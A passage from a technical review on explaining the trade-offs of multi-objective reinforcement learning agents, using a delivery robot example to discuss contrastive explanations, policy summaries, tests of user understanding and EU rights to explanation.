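Kasenberg and colleagues assume that someone has written the norms down, that the outcomes of actions are certain, and that the robot has found the best possible plan. Under these assumptions, the robot can determine with certainty which rules the alternative would have broken. They leave open how to justify a decision that was sensible but turned out badly by chance. Reward decomposition handles chance more easily, because each bar is already an average over possible futures. It also works without the best policy, as long as the bars describe the policy the agent follows. However, it needs accurate forecasts and components that reward what their names suggest.

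The answers also create different expectations about what the robot would do in other situations. If the delivery robot says it turned because helping people is a more important rule than delivering packages, its owner would expect it to turn no matter how many deliveries it missed as a result. According to the table, the advantages of turning add up to 1.6 points and a delivery is worth 0.5, so the robot would drive on if turning meant missing more than 3.2 deliveries. A robot that decides using a weighted sum should state that limit instead of claiming a fixed priority.

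The shopping robot can also plan again under different rules to work out what it would do, whereas a developer using MORAL would have to train another policy.

A developer can still give MORAL's users something close to a norm-based answer by simulating the robot many times from the same state, starting with each of the two actions, and counting deliveries, people helped and broken vases. The answer might be that driving on would have broken two more vases on average. This answer does not depend on the learned forecasts or on a vase component. The owner would still need the bars to find out whether the robot's reward for turning came from "help" or from another component.

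## Explaining the trade-offs of a whole policy

Reward bars explain a single turn, but an owner may also want to know whether the robot helps people often enough. To judge that, the owner needs to know what other policies would achieve. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents explanations that make this comparison for a robot driving through a building. The robot tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where it would disturb people. These aims conflict when, for example, the shortest route is full of obstacles.

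### Gains, losses and a reason

For each objective, the method looks for a plan that does better on it than the robot's own. If there is one, the robot fills in a template with the gain, a map of the alternative, the loss on other objectives and the reason for rejecting it, which is always that the gain is not worth the loss. If no plan would do better, the robot reports that its own plan already achieves the best possible value.

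The template also works for the delivery robot. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.6 on deliveries makes the robot follow policy A, which makes 6 deliveries and helps 2 people, rather than policy B, which makes 3 deliveries and helps 6 people. The robot could explain: "I could help four more people per run by following policy B. However, I would deliver three fewer packages. I decided not to do that because the extra help is not worth the lost deliveries."

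An owner can disagree with this explanation without knowing any weights. An owner who would gladly give up three deliveries to help four people learns from it that the robot's priorities differ from their own. The explanation gives only an upper limit on how many deliveries the robot would give up per person helped, not the exact rate.

Sukkerd and colleagues also adapt the wording to what each objective measures. The robot reports travel time in minutes and the expected number of collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the designer assigns penalty points to different degrees of it. Because a total would mean little to a user, the robot instead reports the number of places where it would be not intrusive, somewhat intrusive or very intrusive.

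### Computing the alternatives

To find an alternative that improves objective i, the planner solves

minimise Σ x(s, a) C(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) mᵢ(s, a) ≤ θᵢ

Here x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. C is the weighted cost of that step, with only a small weight on objective i, and mᵢ is the amount of objective i that the step adds, such as seconds of travel time. The limit θᵢ is lower than the value for the robot's own plan. Further conditions ensure that the robot starts in the right place, reaches the goal and leaves every state in between as often as it enters it.

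For the delivery robot, the limit could be a minimum of three people helped. Policy B meets it, and so does policy C, with 4.2 deliveries and 3.8 people helped. The planner would choose C because it makes more deliveries. No weighted sum would select C, so this method can show owners options they could not reach by changing the weights.

Sukkerd and colleagues also require the plan to assign one action to each state. Otherwise the planner could mix A and B at random. For example, it could in effect follow A three times out of four and B the rest of the time, averaging 5.25 deliveries and 3 people helped. They exclude such mixtures because the robot carries out a plan only once and random plans are harder to describe.

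The developer still has to decide how large the improvement should be. A very small one may produce an alternative so similar to the robot's own plan that the user learns little from it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask for a larger improvement but make it a soft limit, which the planner may miss at a penalty. They do not specify the size of the limit or the penalty, but suggest that a user's question could set the limit.

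This decision can change what an owner concludes. Suppose an owner values helping one person at 0.8 of a delivery. If the robot presents only C as an alternative to A, the owner compares a gain worth 1.44 deliveries with a loss of 1.8 and agrees with the robot. If it presents B, the gain is worth 3.2 deliveries and the loss is 3, so the owner disagrees. An explanation that mentions only C would be correct, but it would leave this owner satisfied with A even though they would prefer B.

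### The user study

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers to the checks. Each of the remaining 99 received a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel time, and had to treat these as their own priorities. They then looked at three maps, each showing a route the robot proposed, judged whether that route was the best available at those prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios and with different prices in the other half.

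All participants saw the route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty also received explanations with one to three alternatives, while the other 49 did not. The next table gives the probability of a correct judgment for a typical participant and question, calculated from the study's regression results.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shares the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
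| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.03 to 7.12. Sukkerd and colleagues also write that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which confuses odds with probability. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. When the probability rises from 68 to 89 per cent, it increases by a factor of 1.3, while the odds rise from about 2.1 to 8.1, a factor of 3.8.

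Participants found it much harder to judge a robot whose priorities differed from theirs. The odds of a correct answer were 0.36 times as high as for a robot that shared their priorities (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.70). Without explanations, a typical participant did slightly worse than chance. Even with explanations, about a quarter of the judgments would be wrong.

Participants were about equally confident whether or not the robot shared their priorities, so their confidence did not indicate a mismatch. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on average. This increase was mostly justified, because a combined score that rewarded confidence in correct answers and penalised it in wrong ones also rose, by 1.72 points on a scale from −4 to 4.

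The explanations may have helped mainly by showing participants the alternatives. Participants could use a calculator, so those with explanations could add up the cost of each alternative and compare it with that of the robot's route. The others had to find alternatives on the map and estimate their consequences. No group saw the alternatives without the robot's reason for rejecting them, so the study cannot show whether the reason helped. The prices also made the task easier than it would be for a real owner, who has to decide how many deliveries helping someone is worth.

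### Replacing the planner with a trained network

Each statement in the template is less certain for MORAL's agents than for the robot in the study. The robot's designers gave it a model of the building with the probability of every outcome and defined the costs by hand, and its planner could find the best plan for those costs. MORAL's agents lack these advantages. A trained network takes the place of the plan, and other networks supply the norm rewards.

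Without a model, the developer has to estimate gains and losses by running each policy many times. Suppose the number of deliveries varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2. After five runs of each policy, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.3 deliveries, so the gap of 1.8 between A and C could easily be due to chance. After 50 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.4.

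Exact planning is also impractical for a world like Delivery, because the calculation needs a variable for every action in every state. Training can replace it but may not find the best policy. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) reports that in a small test problem called Space Traders, a standard learning algorithm found the best policy in only 1 of 20 runs, and an improved algorithm found it in 14.

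A robot trained this way can truthfully claim only that training did not find an alternative that helps more people, not that none exists. Its own policy may also be worse than it needs to be. If a policy with 6 deliveries and 3 people helped exists, the robot could help one more person without losing a delivery, and its claim that helping more people is not worth the lost deliveries would be false.

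Computation is the main practical obstacle, since every alternative policy may need its own training run. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, point out that learning a policy for each set of weights is inefficient because the best policy can change sharply with the weights, especially when objectives conflict strongly. They propose keeping a small set of policies and choosing among them. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, needed a university's high-performance computer to train sets of 80 policies for a running robot and 160 for a hopping one. An explanation needs far fewer policies, and a method such as LEMUR, which already trains six, would supply some of them.

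Retraining also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Mone and colleagues warn that a small change in the weights can lead to drastically different behaviour after retraining. Some of the difference between A and a retrained B may therefore come from chance in training. To estimate how much, a developer could train several policies with the original weights and compare them.

A separate problem is that users may not understand the units. Zhan and Cao (2019), in *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation*, applied a similar template to a learned policy for a simulated robot. To find alternatives, they start from the current policy's expected value on one objective, raise it in steps, and look for the best compatible values on the others. One of their example sentences is "the expected alive bonus is 150". An alive bonus is typically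 a reward for each time step in which a simulated robot stays upright, but a user cannot tell whether 150 is a lot.

Learned norm rewards are harder to explain, because even the developer may not know what one point of "help" means. A developer can avoid this problem by counting events, such as broken vases, as Sukkerd and colleagues do for intrusiveness.

A cautious explanation for the delivery robot might then be: "In 50 test runs, a version of me that gave helping people a higher priority helped about four more per run, made about three fewer deliveries and broke one fewer vase. Judging by your earlier answers, you would probably not want this." The word "probably" is necessary because MORAL only estimates the user's weights.

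### Summarising a set of policies

A user cannot compare dozens of policies one by one. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) groups them by what they achieve and how they behave. It describes what a policy achieves by its average return on each objective, and how it behaves by the five states, from 50 runs, in which the Q-values of the best and worst actions differ most.

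Policies with similar returns may behave differently, so an algorithm generates many groupings and keeps those that offer the best compromises between similar returns and similar behaviour within each group. The user or an analyst then picks one grouping. For users without technical knowledge, Osika and colleagues suggest showing one typical policy from each group.

In the researchers' main example, a car on a simulated motorway should drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right-hand lane. They tried 1,000 sets of weights and ended up with 12 policies. All 12 avoided collisions well, so the choice was between speed and keeping right. The researchers grouped the policies by returns and then separately by behaviour, and the two groupings mostly agreed little more than random ones would.

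Videos of three fast policies with similar returns showed that two overtook readily, while the third stayed well behind the car in front and overtook cautiously. Osika and colleagues note that such caution can be dangerous on a real road. A user who compared only speed and lane position would not have noticed the third policy's caution.

They did not test whether the groups help anyone choose, and they name user studies as the next step. The method also depends on Q-values, which MORAL's policy does not provide. Five states give only a limited description of a policy. Mone and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier method, call it highly sensitive to design choices.

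Their own method describes behaviour without Q-values. A neural network converts each run, with all its states and actions, into three numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers. They average these numbers over 50 runs of each policy, then look for pairs of policies with similar returns but very different behaviour, and watch videos of them.

In one test, a submarine collects treasure and tries to save time. The treasures lie on both sides of its starting point, so two policies can have nearly the same returns even though one always goes left and the other right. The method correctly separated these policies. For the hopping robot, it flagged two policies with similar returns. In the videos, one lunged forward with large movements while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. For the running robot, the differences between the selected policies were hard to see.

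The three numbers are unlabelled, so someone has to watch the videos to find out how two policies differ. Mone and colleagues stress that the method cannot show whether a difference matters. If the submarine must not enter the waters on the left, the difference is crucial, and the designer has left out an objective. A developer could likewise use the method on delivery robots to find two policies that deliver and help equally often but treat vases differently.

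### Which behaviour produces the trade-off

Summaries compare policies with one another, but they do not show which parts of a policy's behaviour serve which objective. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to find out by removing one kind of behaviour at a time. They study a network that receives the weights as an additional input, so it can follow different trade-offs without retraining. A network of this kind could also supply cheap alternatives for a contrastive explanation. For each set of weights, TREX takes these steps:

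1. It records 25 runs of the network, with a random action in 5 per cent of steps.
2. It cuts the runs into overlapping segments of 20 steps and converts each segment into a list of numbers.
3. It sorts similar segments into clusters.
4. It trains a smaller network to imitate all the segments, and one further network for each cluster, with that cluster's segments left out.
5. It compares the returns of each further network with those of the network trained on all the segments.

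If a robot trained without a cluster is faster but uses more energy, the behaviour in that cluster probably saved energy but slowed the robot down. The next table shows results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with equal weights on speed and saving energy. Higher returns are better on both objectives, and the percentages compare each network with the one trained on all the data.

| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Attribution score |
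|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 | – |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) | 0.488 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) | 0.297 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) | 0.394 |

The videos support the result for cluster 0, where the robot takes small, slow hops. In their discussion, however, Rajapakse and colleagues reverse this result, writing that removing the cluster saved energy and reduced speed. The result for cluster 1 is harder to explain, because they describe its strides as long and fast, like those in cluster 2, yet the robot became faster without them. Perhaps these strides are faster than the hops in cluster 0 but slower than the strides in cluster 2.

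The attribution score should measure how far the balance between the objectives shifts. The printed formula is

score = |w₁ΔR¹ − w₂ΔR¹|

where ΔR¹ is the relative loss on objective 1. The formula contains this loss twice and omits objective 2, so with equal weights every score would be zero. The second ΔR¹ should presumably be ΔR², the relative loss on objective 2.

Even the corrected formula does not match all the published scores. The HalfCheetah scores are the difference between the two losses without the weights, while the scores for the other two robots in the study include the weights. With the weights, the HalfCheetah score of 0.488 in the table would be 0.244, so the HalfCheetah scores are not comparable with those of the other robots.

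The weights can also make a general loss of performance look like a trade-off. If the robot loses 20 per cent on both objectives and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the weighted score is |0.05 − 0.15| = 0.10, although the balance between the objectives has not changed. The unweighted difference would correctly be zero.

A behaviour with a low score can still be important. Another robot, a four-legged walker called Ant, earns rewards for distance in two perpendicular directions. With equal weights, removing one cluster reduced both returns by 13 to 14 per cent, although that cluster's score was only 0.004. In that cluster, the robot walked diagonally at high speed and so made progress on both objectives. An explanation that listed only the highest-scoring clusters would leave out this behaviour.

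All the networks in these comparisons are imitations, so TREX explains the original network only as far as the imitation trained on all the segments resembles it. For HalfCheetah at equal weights, the imitation's speed return was about 10 per cent lower than the original's. For Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, with a weight of 0.25 on distance, the imitation's distance return was 36 per cent higher than the original's. This error was larger than the effect of removing any cluster, which never changed the imitation's distance return by more than 28 per cent.

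The published tables also give only one result for each network, so readers cannot tell how much the returns would vary if the researchers trained the same network again. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are mismatched and that the method requires a lot of training. HalfCheetah alone required 15 imitations for three sets of weights.

For the delivery robot, one cluster might contain detours to people in need. If an imitation trained without these detours delivered more packages and helped fewer people, a developer could tell the owner that the detours are how the robot gives up deliveries to help people. The developer should first check that the imitation trained on all the segments makes the same detours as the robot. The owner would still not know how many deliveries the robot would give up to help one more person.

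## Testing whether users understand the explanation

After telling an owner that the robot gives up deliveries to help people, a developer still has to find out what the owner learned. This requires a separate test for each of four possible failures. The explanation could be wrong about why the robot makes its detours, or correct but too vague for the owner to predict the next one. The owner might also not notice that the robot gives up more deliveries than they would like, or be overconfident in their judgment.

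### Tests that can disagree

Suppose the robot helps someone whenever the detour takes at most four steps, because a longer one would mean giving up too many deliveries. Its owner lives in a flat with small rooms, where everyone in the robot's room is within four steps and everyone else is farther away. The table compares three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Faithful? | Good predictions in the flat? | Good predictions in a larger house? |
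|---|---|---|---|
| "Deliveries have a weight of 0.6 and helping has a weight of 0.4." | Yes | No | No |
| "I help people who are in the same room." | No | Yes | No |
| "I help people if the detour takes at most four steps." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The list of weights is accurate, but the owner cannot work out from it how long a detour the robot will accept. The rule about rooms works every time in the flat, although the robot does not use rooms to make its choice. The rule would fail in a house with a large living room, where the robot would drive past someone six steps away. A developer could catch this error by simulating a larger room first. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible but invalid explanations may increase trust without basing it on how the agent decides.

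Even an owner who has been told the four-step rule may not notice that they disagree with it. An owner who wants the robot to help anyone within eight steps might never think of a person six steps away. The developer can describe such a person and ask whether the robot would help and whether it should. The first answer tests whether the owner can predict what the robot will do, and comparing the two answers shows whether the owner has noticed the mismatch.

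Different weights do not always mean a mismatch. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a kind of driving test that checks an agent's values with as few questions as possible. They define exact alignment in a given environment as

OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

where R is the person's reward function, R′ is the robot's, and OPT is the set of best policies for a reward function. Every policy that is best for the robot must also be best for the person. In the earlier example, policy A makes 6 deliveries and helps 2 people, policy B makes 3 and helps 6, and A is better above a delivery weight of 0.57. An owner with a weight of 0.8 and a robot with one of 0.95 are therefore aligned, but an owner with a weight of 0.55 and a robot with one of 0.6 are not, although their weights are much closer. A test of whether owners notice a mismatch should therefore include choices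 near the switching point.

Confidence needs to be measured separately from accuracy. An owner who gets five out of ten predictions right but claims to be 90 per cent sure of each is overconfident. Another owner with five right answers might claim to be 50 per cent sure every time, which matches their overall accuracy but does not help to tell the right predictions from the wrong ones. Confidence is useful when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

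Scores also depend on the mix of test scenes. If the robot drives on in 16 of 20 scenes, someone who always predicts "drive on" scores 80 per cent without understanding anything. If it drives on in only ten of the 20, a person who guesses has only about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right.

### Scoring what people have learned

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned to compare six types of explanation for reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. Three describe the features, through a full list with weights, a list of the most important ones, or an *abstraction*, which merges several features into a broader concept. The other three show behaviour, through the best and worst runs, scenes in which the choice of action matters most, or reward bars.

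They also proposed four tests of understanding, in which participants describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick and weigh the relevant features from a list that includes false ones, choose the best of several runs, or demonstrate the best run themselves. Anderson and colleagues had relied on free descriptions and predictions in their study of reward bars.

The thesis *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) found that knowing an agent's weights is partly separate from knowing its behaviour. An experiment with people and a factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, point to two components: how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and how closely the resulting policies match.

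Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use one score for each component. The score for features compares rankings:

feature ranking = comparisons in both rankings / comparisons in either ranking

Suppose the robot's weights rank deliveries above helping and helping above vases, giving three pairwise comparisons. A user who swaps helping and vases gets two of them right and adds a wrong one, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The score does not depend on the size of the weights, so a user with a perfect score may still not know which side of the switching point the robot is on.

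The score for behaviour asks how much reward the user's own demonstration would earn:

best demonstration = 1 − (best reward − user's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

At a delivery weight of 0.6, A earns 4.4 points and B earns 4.2. If the worst possible run earns 0, a user who demonstrates B instead of A scores 1 − 0.2/4.4 = 0.95 out of 1, even though they expect half as many deliveries and three times as much help as the robot provides. When testing whether users understand a trade-off, researchers should therefore also report how far the demonstration differs from the robot's behavior on each objective.

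### Complete information and workload

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) tested many types of explanation in experiments with people. They varied the complexity of the reward function, measured by its number of features, and found that more features led to a higher workload and poorer understanding. Direct information about the reward function was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information was also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than the remaining types and, when the reward function was complex, were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

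The 2021 plan predicted that showing behaviour would work better than describing features once reward functions became complex. The results do not support this, which is encouraging for developers who want to show users the weights. But seeing a weight helps users only if they know what it multiplies. Sanneman and Shah note that direct explanations may be infeasible when people cannot interpret the features, as with deep reinforcement learning. MORAL's learned components raise this problem even when there are few weights.

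Workload also depends on what else the user is doing. Sanneman varied how many tasks people performed while receiving an explanation and how many agents were involved. Across these experiments, more complete information again increased workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the domain, the situation and the user. An explanation that works for a participant with nothing else to do may fail for an owner who reads it while cooking.

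Sanneman and colleagues investigated whether a formula could predict understanding and workload before anyone sees the explanation. They generated abstractions with the *information bottleneck*, a method that solves

maximise I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

X is the detailed description of a situation, Y is the situation's reward, and Z is the group to which the abstraction assigns the situation. I(Y; Z) measures how much information the group provides about the reward, and I(X; Z), the complexity, measures how much detail the group retains. A larger β produces simpler groupings.

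In one experiment, participants had to find the most rewarding path through a five-by-five grid of squares, each worth between −1 and 1. They saw a heat map that sorted the squares into one to eight groups. The researchers measured each map's *complexity* in bits. Four groups of equal size would have 2 bits, and eight would have 3. They also calculated its *distortion*, the average squared error of the best guess about a square's reward based on its group. If a group contains two squares worth 0.8 and 0.4, the best guess is 0.6 and the distortion is 0.04. Some maps grouped squares by an irrelevant quantity, such as their column, so that distortion could vary while complexity stayed the same.

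Fifty-one people completed the survey, and the researchers excluded six for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Relationship | Random rewards | Rewards that fall with distance from one square |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
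| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the two grids, all three relationships were significant. The strong result for feature ranking is partly due to the design, since nobody can tell from a map which of two squares is worth more if both have the same colour. The correlations for demonstrations are weaker but more informative, because participants had to turn the map into a plan.

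A second experiment, which 47 people completed, made this step harder. The reward depended on the amount of blue in a colour, and participants planned a path through a grid of coloured samples. Maps with less distortion were still associated with better feature rankings, but no longer with significantly better demonstrations. Sanneman and colleagues point to the more complex visualisations as an explanation. People could apparently learn which colours were valuable without being able to use this to plan a route.

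### Correcting the reward through explanations

People can also use an explanation to correct the agent. In Sanneman and Shah's (2023) *transparent value alignment* approach, the agent infers a person's goals and explains what it has inferred, so the person can see the gaps and teach it more effectively.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, turn a similar idea into an algorithm. In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which the driver stops for people with dogs. No recording shows a dog alone, so the car may have learned to stop only for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object at all. The algorithm repeats these steps:

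1. It picks the reward function that best fits the rankings of recorded runs and any earlier feedback.
2. For chosen situations from the recordings, it shows a tester the reward and how much each feature contributed.
3. If the tester rejects an explanation, it offers one from another plausible reward function and asks which is closer to the correct reasoning.
4. It uses the answers to update its estimate and starts again, until an explanation for every chosen situation passes.

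If dogs contribute almost nothing to the reward in a scene with a person and a dog, the tester can infer that the car may not stop for a dog alone. The explanation therefore exposes an error in a situation the recordings don't include. With weighted sums, adding more recordings of the same kind did not make the learned reward functions more accurate after the first 128 runs.

Mahmud and colleagues show that, for a weighted sum, each choice between two random explanations removes half of the remaining candidates on average, so in theory seven choices would remove more than 99 per cent of them. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

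Feedback on explanations helped or hurt the policy depending on the kind of explanation. In a simulation of the dog example, the best possible policy lost 2.0 points on average, and a policy trained without feedback on explanations lost 4.2. Feedback on explanations that showed the direction of each feature's influence reduced the loss to 2.0. Feedback on saliency maps, which show only the strength of the influence, raised it to 15.6. The maps showed that dogs were important but not whether they were a reason to stop or to drive on.

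Mahmud and colleagues report no trial with people, and their mathematical analysis assumes that the tester always answers correctly. Approving each component would also not settle a trade-off, because a tester might rightly approve of the vase penalty in MORAL's "help" component without learning how the weights affect that penalty.

### People and substitutes for people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use substitutes, such as the neural network in the tests by Wehner and colleagues. A network can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, so it is useful for comparing many versions of an explanation. But it can use dozens of numerical features that no person would remember, and it lacks a person's knowledge of what a vase is. People could therefore learn either more or less from an explanation than the network does.

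Distortion is also a substitute for measuring people's understanding directly, but Sanneman and colleagues compared it with people's answers. It predicted both kinds of understanding in the grid experiment but only feature rankings in the colour experiment. A developer could use such a measure to discard poor explanations, but would still have to test the rest on people doing the task they need the explanation for.

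The study by Towers and colleagues showed that people's opinions of an explanation are no replacement for a test. In *Evaluating human like explanations for robot actions* (2022), non-experts rated explanations based on the probability of success higher than technical ones based on Q-values. This shows which explanations they preferred, but not that they could predict what the robot would do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined the objective and subjective effects of six kinds of explanation in a study of 286 people, including a group that received no explanation. It highlights the benefits of counterfactual explanations and the shortcomings of confidence scores.

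Real owners also lack the price list that Sukkerd and colleagues gave participants in their navigation study. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving developers a measure of whether a reward function accurately encodes a particular person's preferences.

The experiments on reward bars, robot routes and heat maps all used rewards or costs that researchers had specified, so they could compare participants' beliefs with a known answer. These experiments do not establish how well people would understand a policy trained on several learned norm rewards. To test that, researchers would first have to audit each reward. Otherwise they might mark a participant wrong for saying that the "help" reward encourages the agent to protect vases, even if it does.

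### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" entitles the customer to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

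This right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so it would rarely apply to a robot's choice of route. A list of weights would probably not satisfy it. A customer who reads "Income 0.6, payment history 0.4" cannot tell how the system used their income or whether a higher income would have led to a contract. A contrastive explanation that included the income needed for a contract would come closer.

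Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Weights might describe some of the main elements, but they would not explain the system's role.

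The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its formal date may not have changed. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

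### A checklist for explanations of trade-offs

| Question | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation name the people whose behaviour or choices supplied the norm? | Users mistake a habit of the demonstrators for an approved rule. |
| Has the developer checked what each component rewards in the states that the policy reaches? | A component called "help" also penalises broken vases, or rewards something unrelated in unfamiliar states. |
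| Does the explanation give units and an exchange rate along with the weights? | Users take equal weights for equal priority. |
| Does the behaviour change when the developer changes the stated cause? | The reason is plausible but false, like the rule about rooms. |
| Can users predict choices in new surroundings and near the switching point? | Users have learned a rule that works only in familiar cases, or know the weights but not their effect. |
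| Can users with different priorities say where they disagree with the agent? | Users accept a policy that they would reject if they saw the right alternative. |
| Are users less confident when they are wrong? | The explanation persuades people without informing them. |
| Did users pass these tests under realistic conditions? | The explanation demands more attention than its readers can spare. |
| Does the explanation say how uncertain the weights and the measured gains and losses are? | Users mistake a chance difference between runs, or a guess about their preferences, for a settled fact. |
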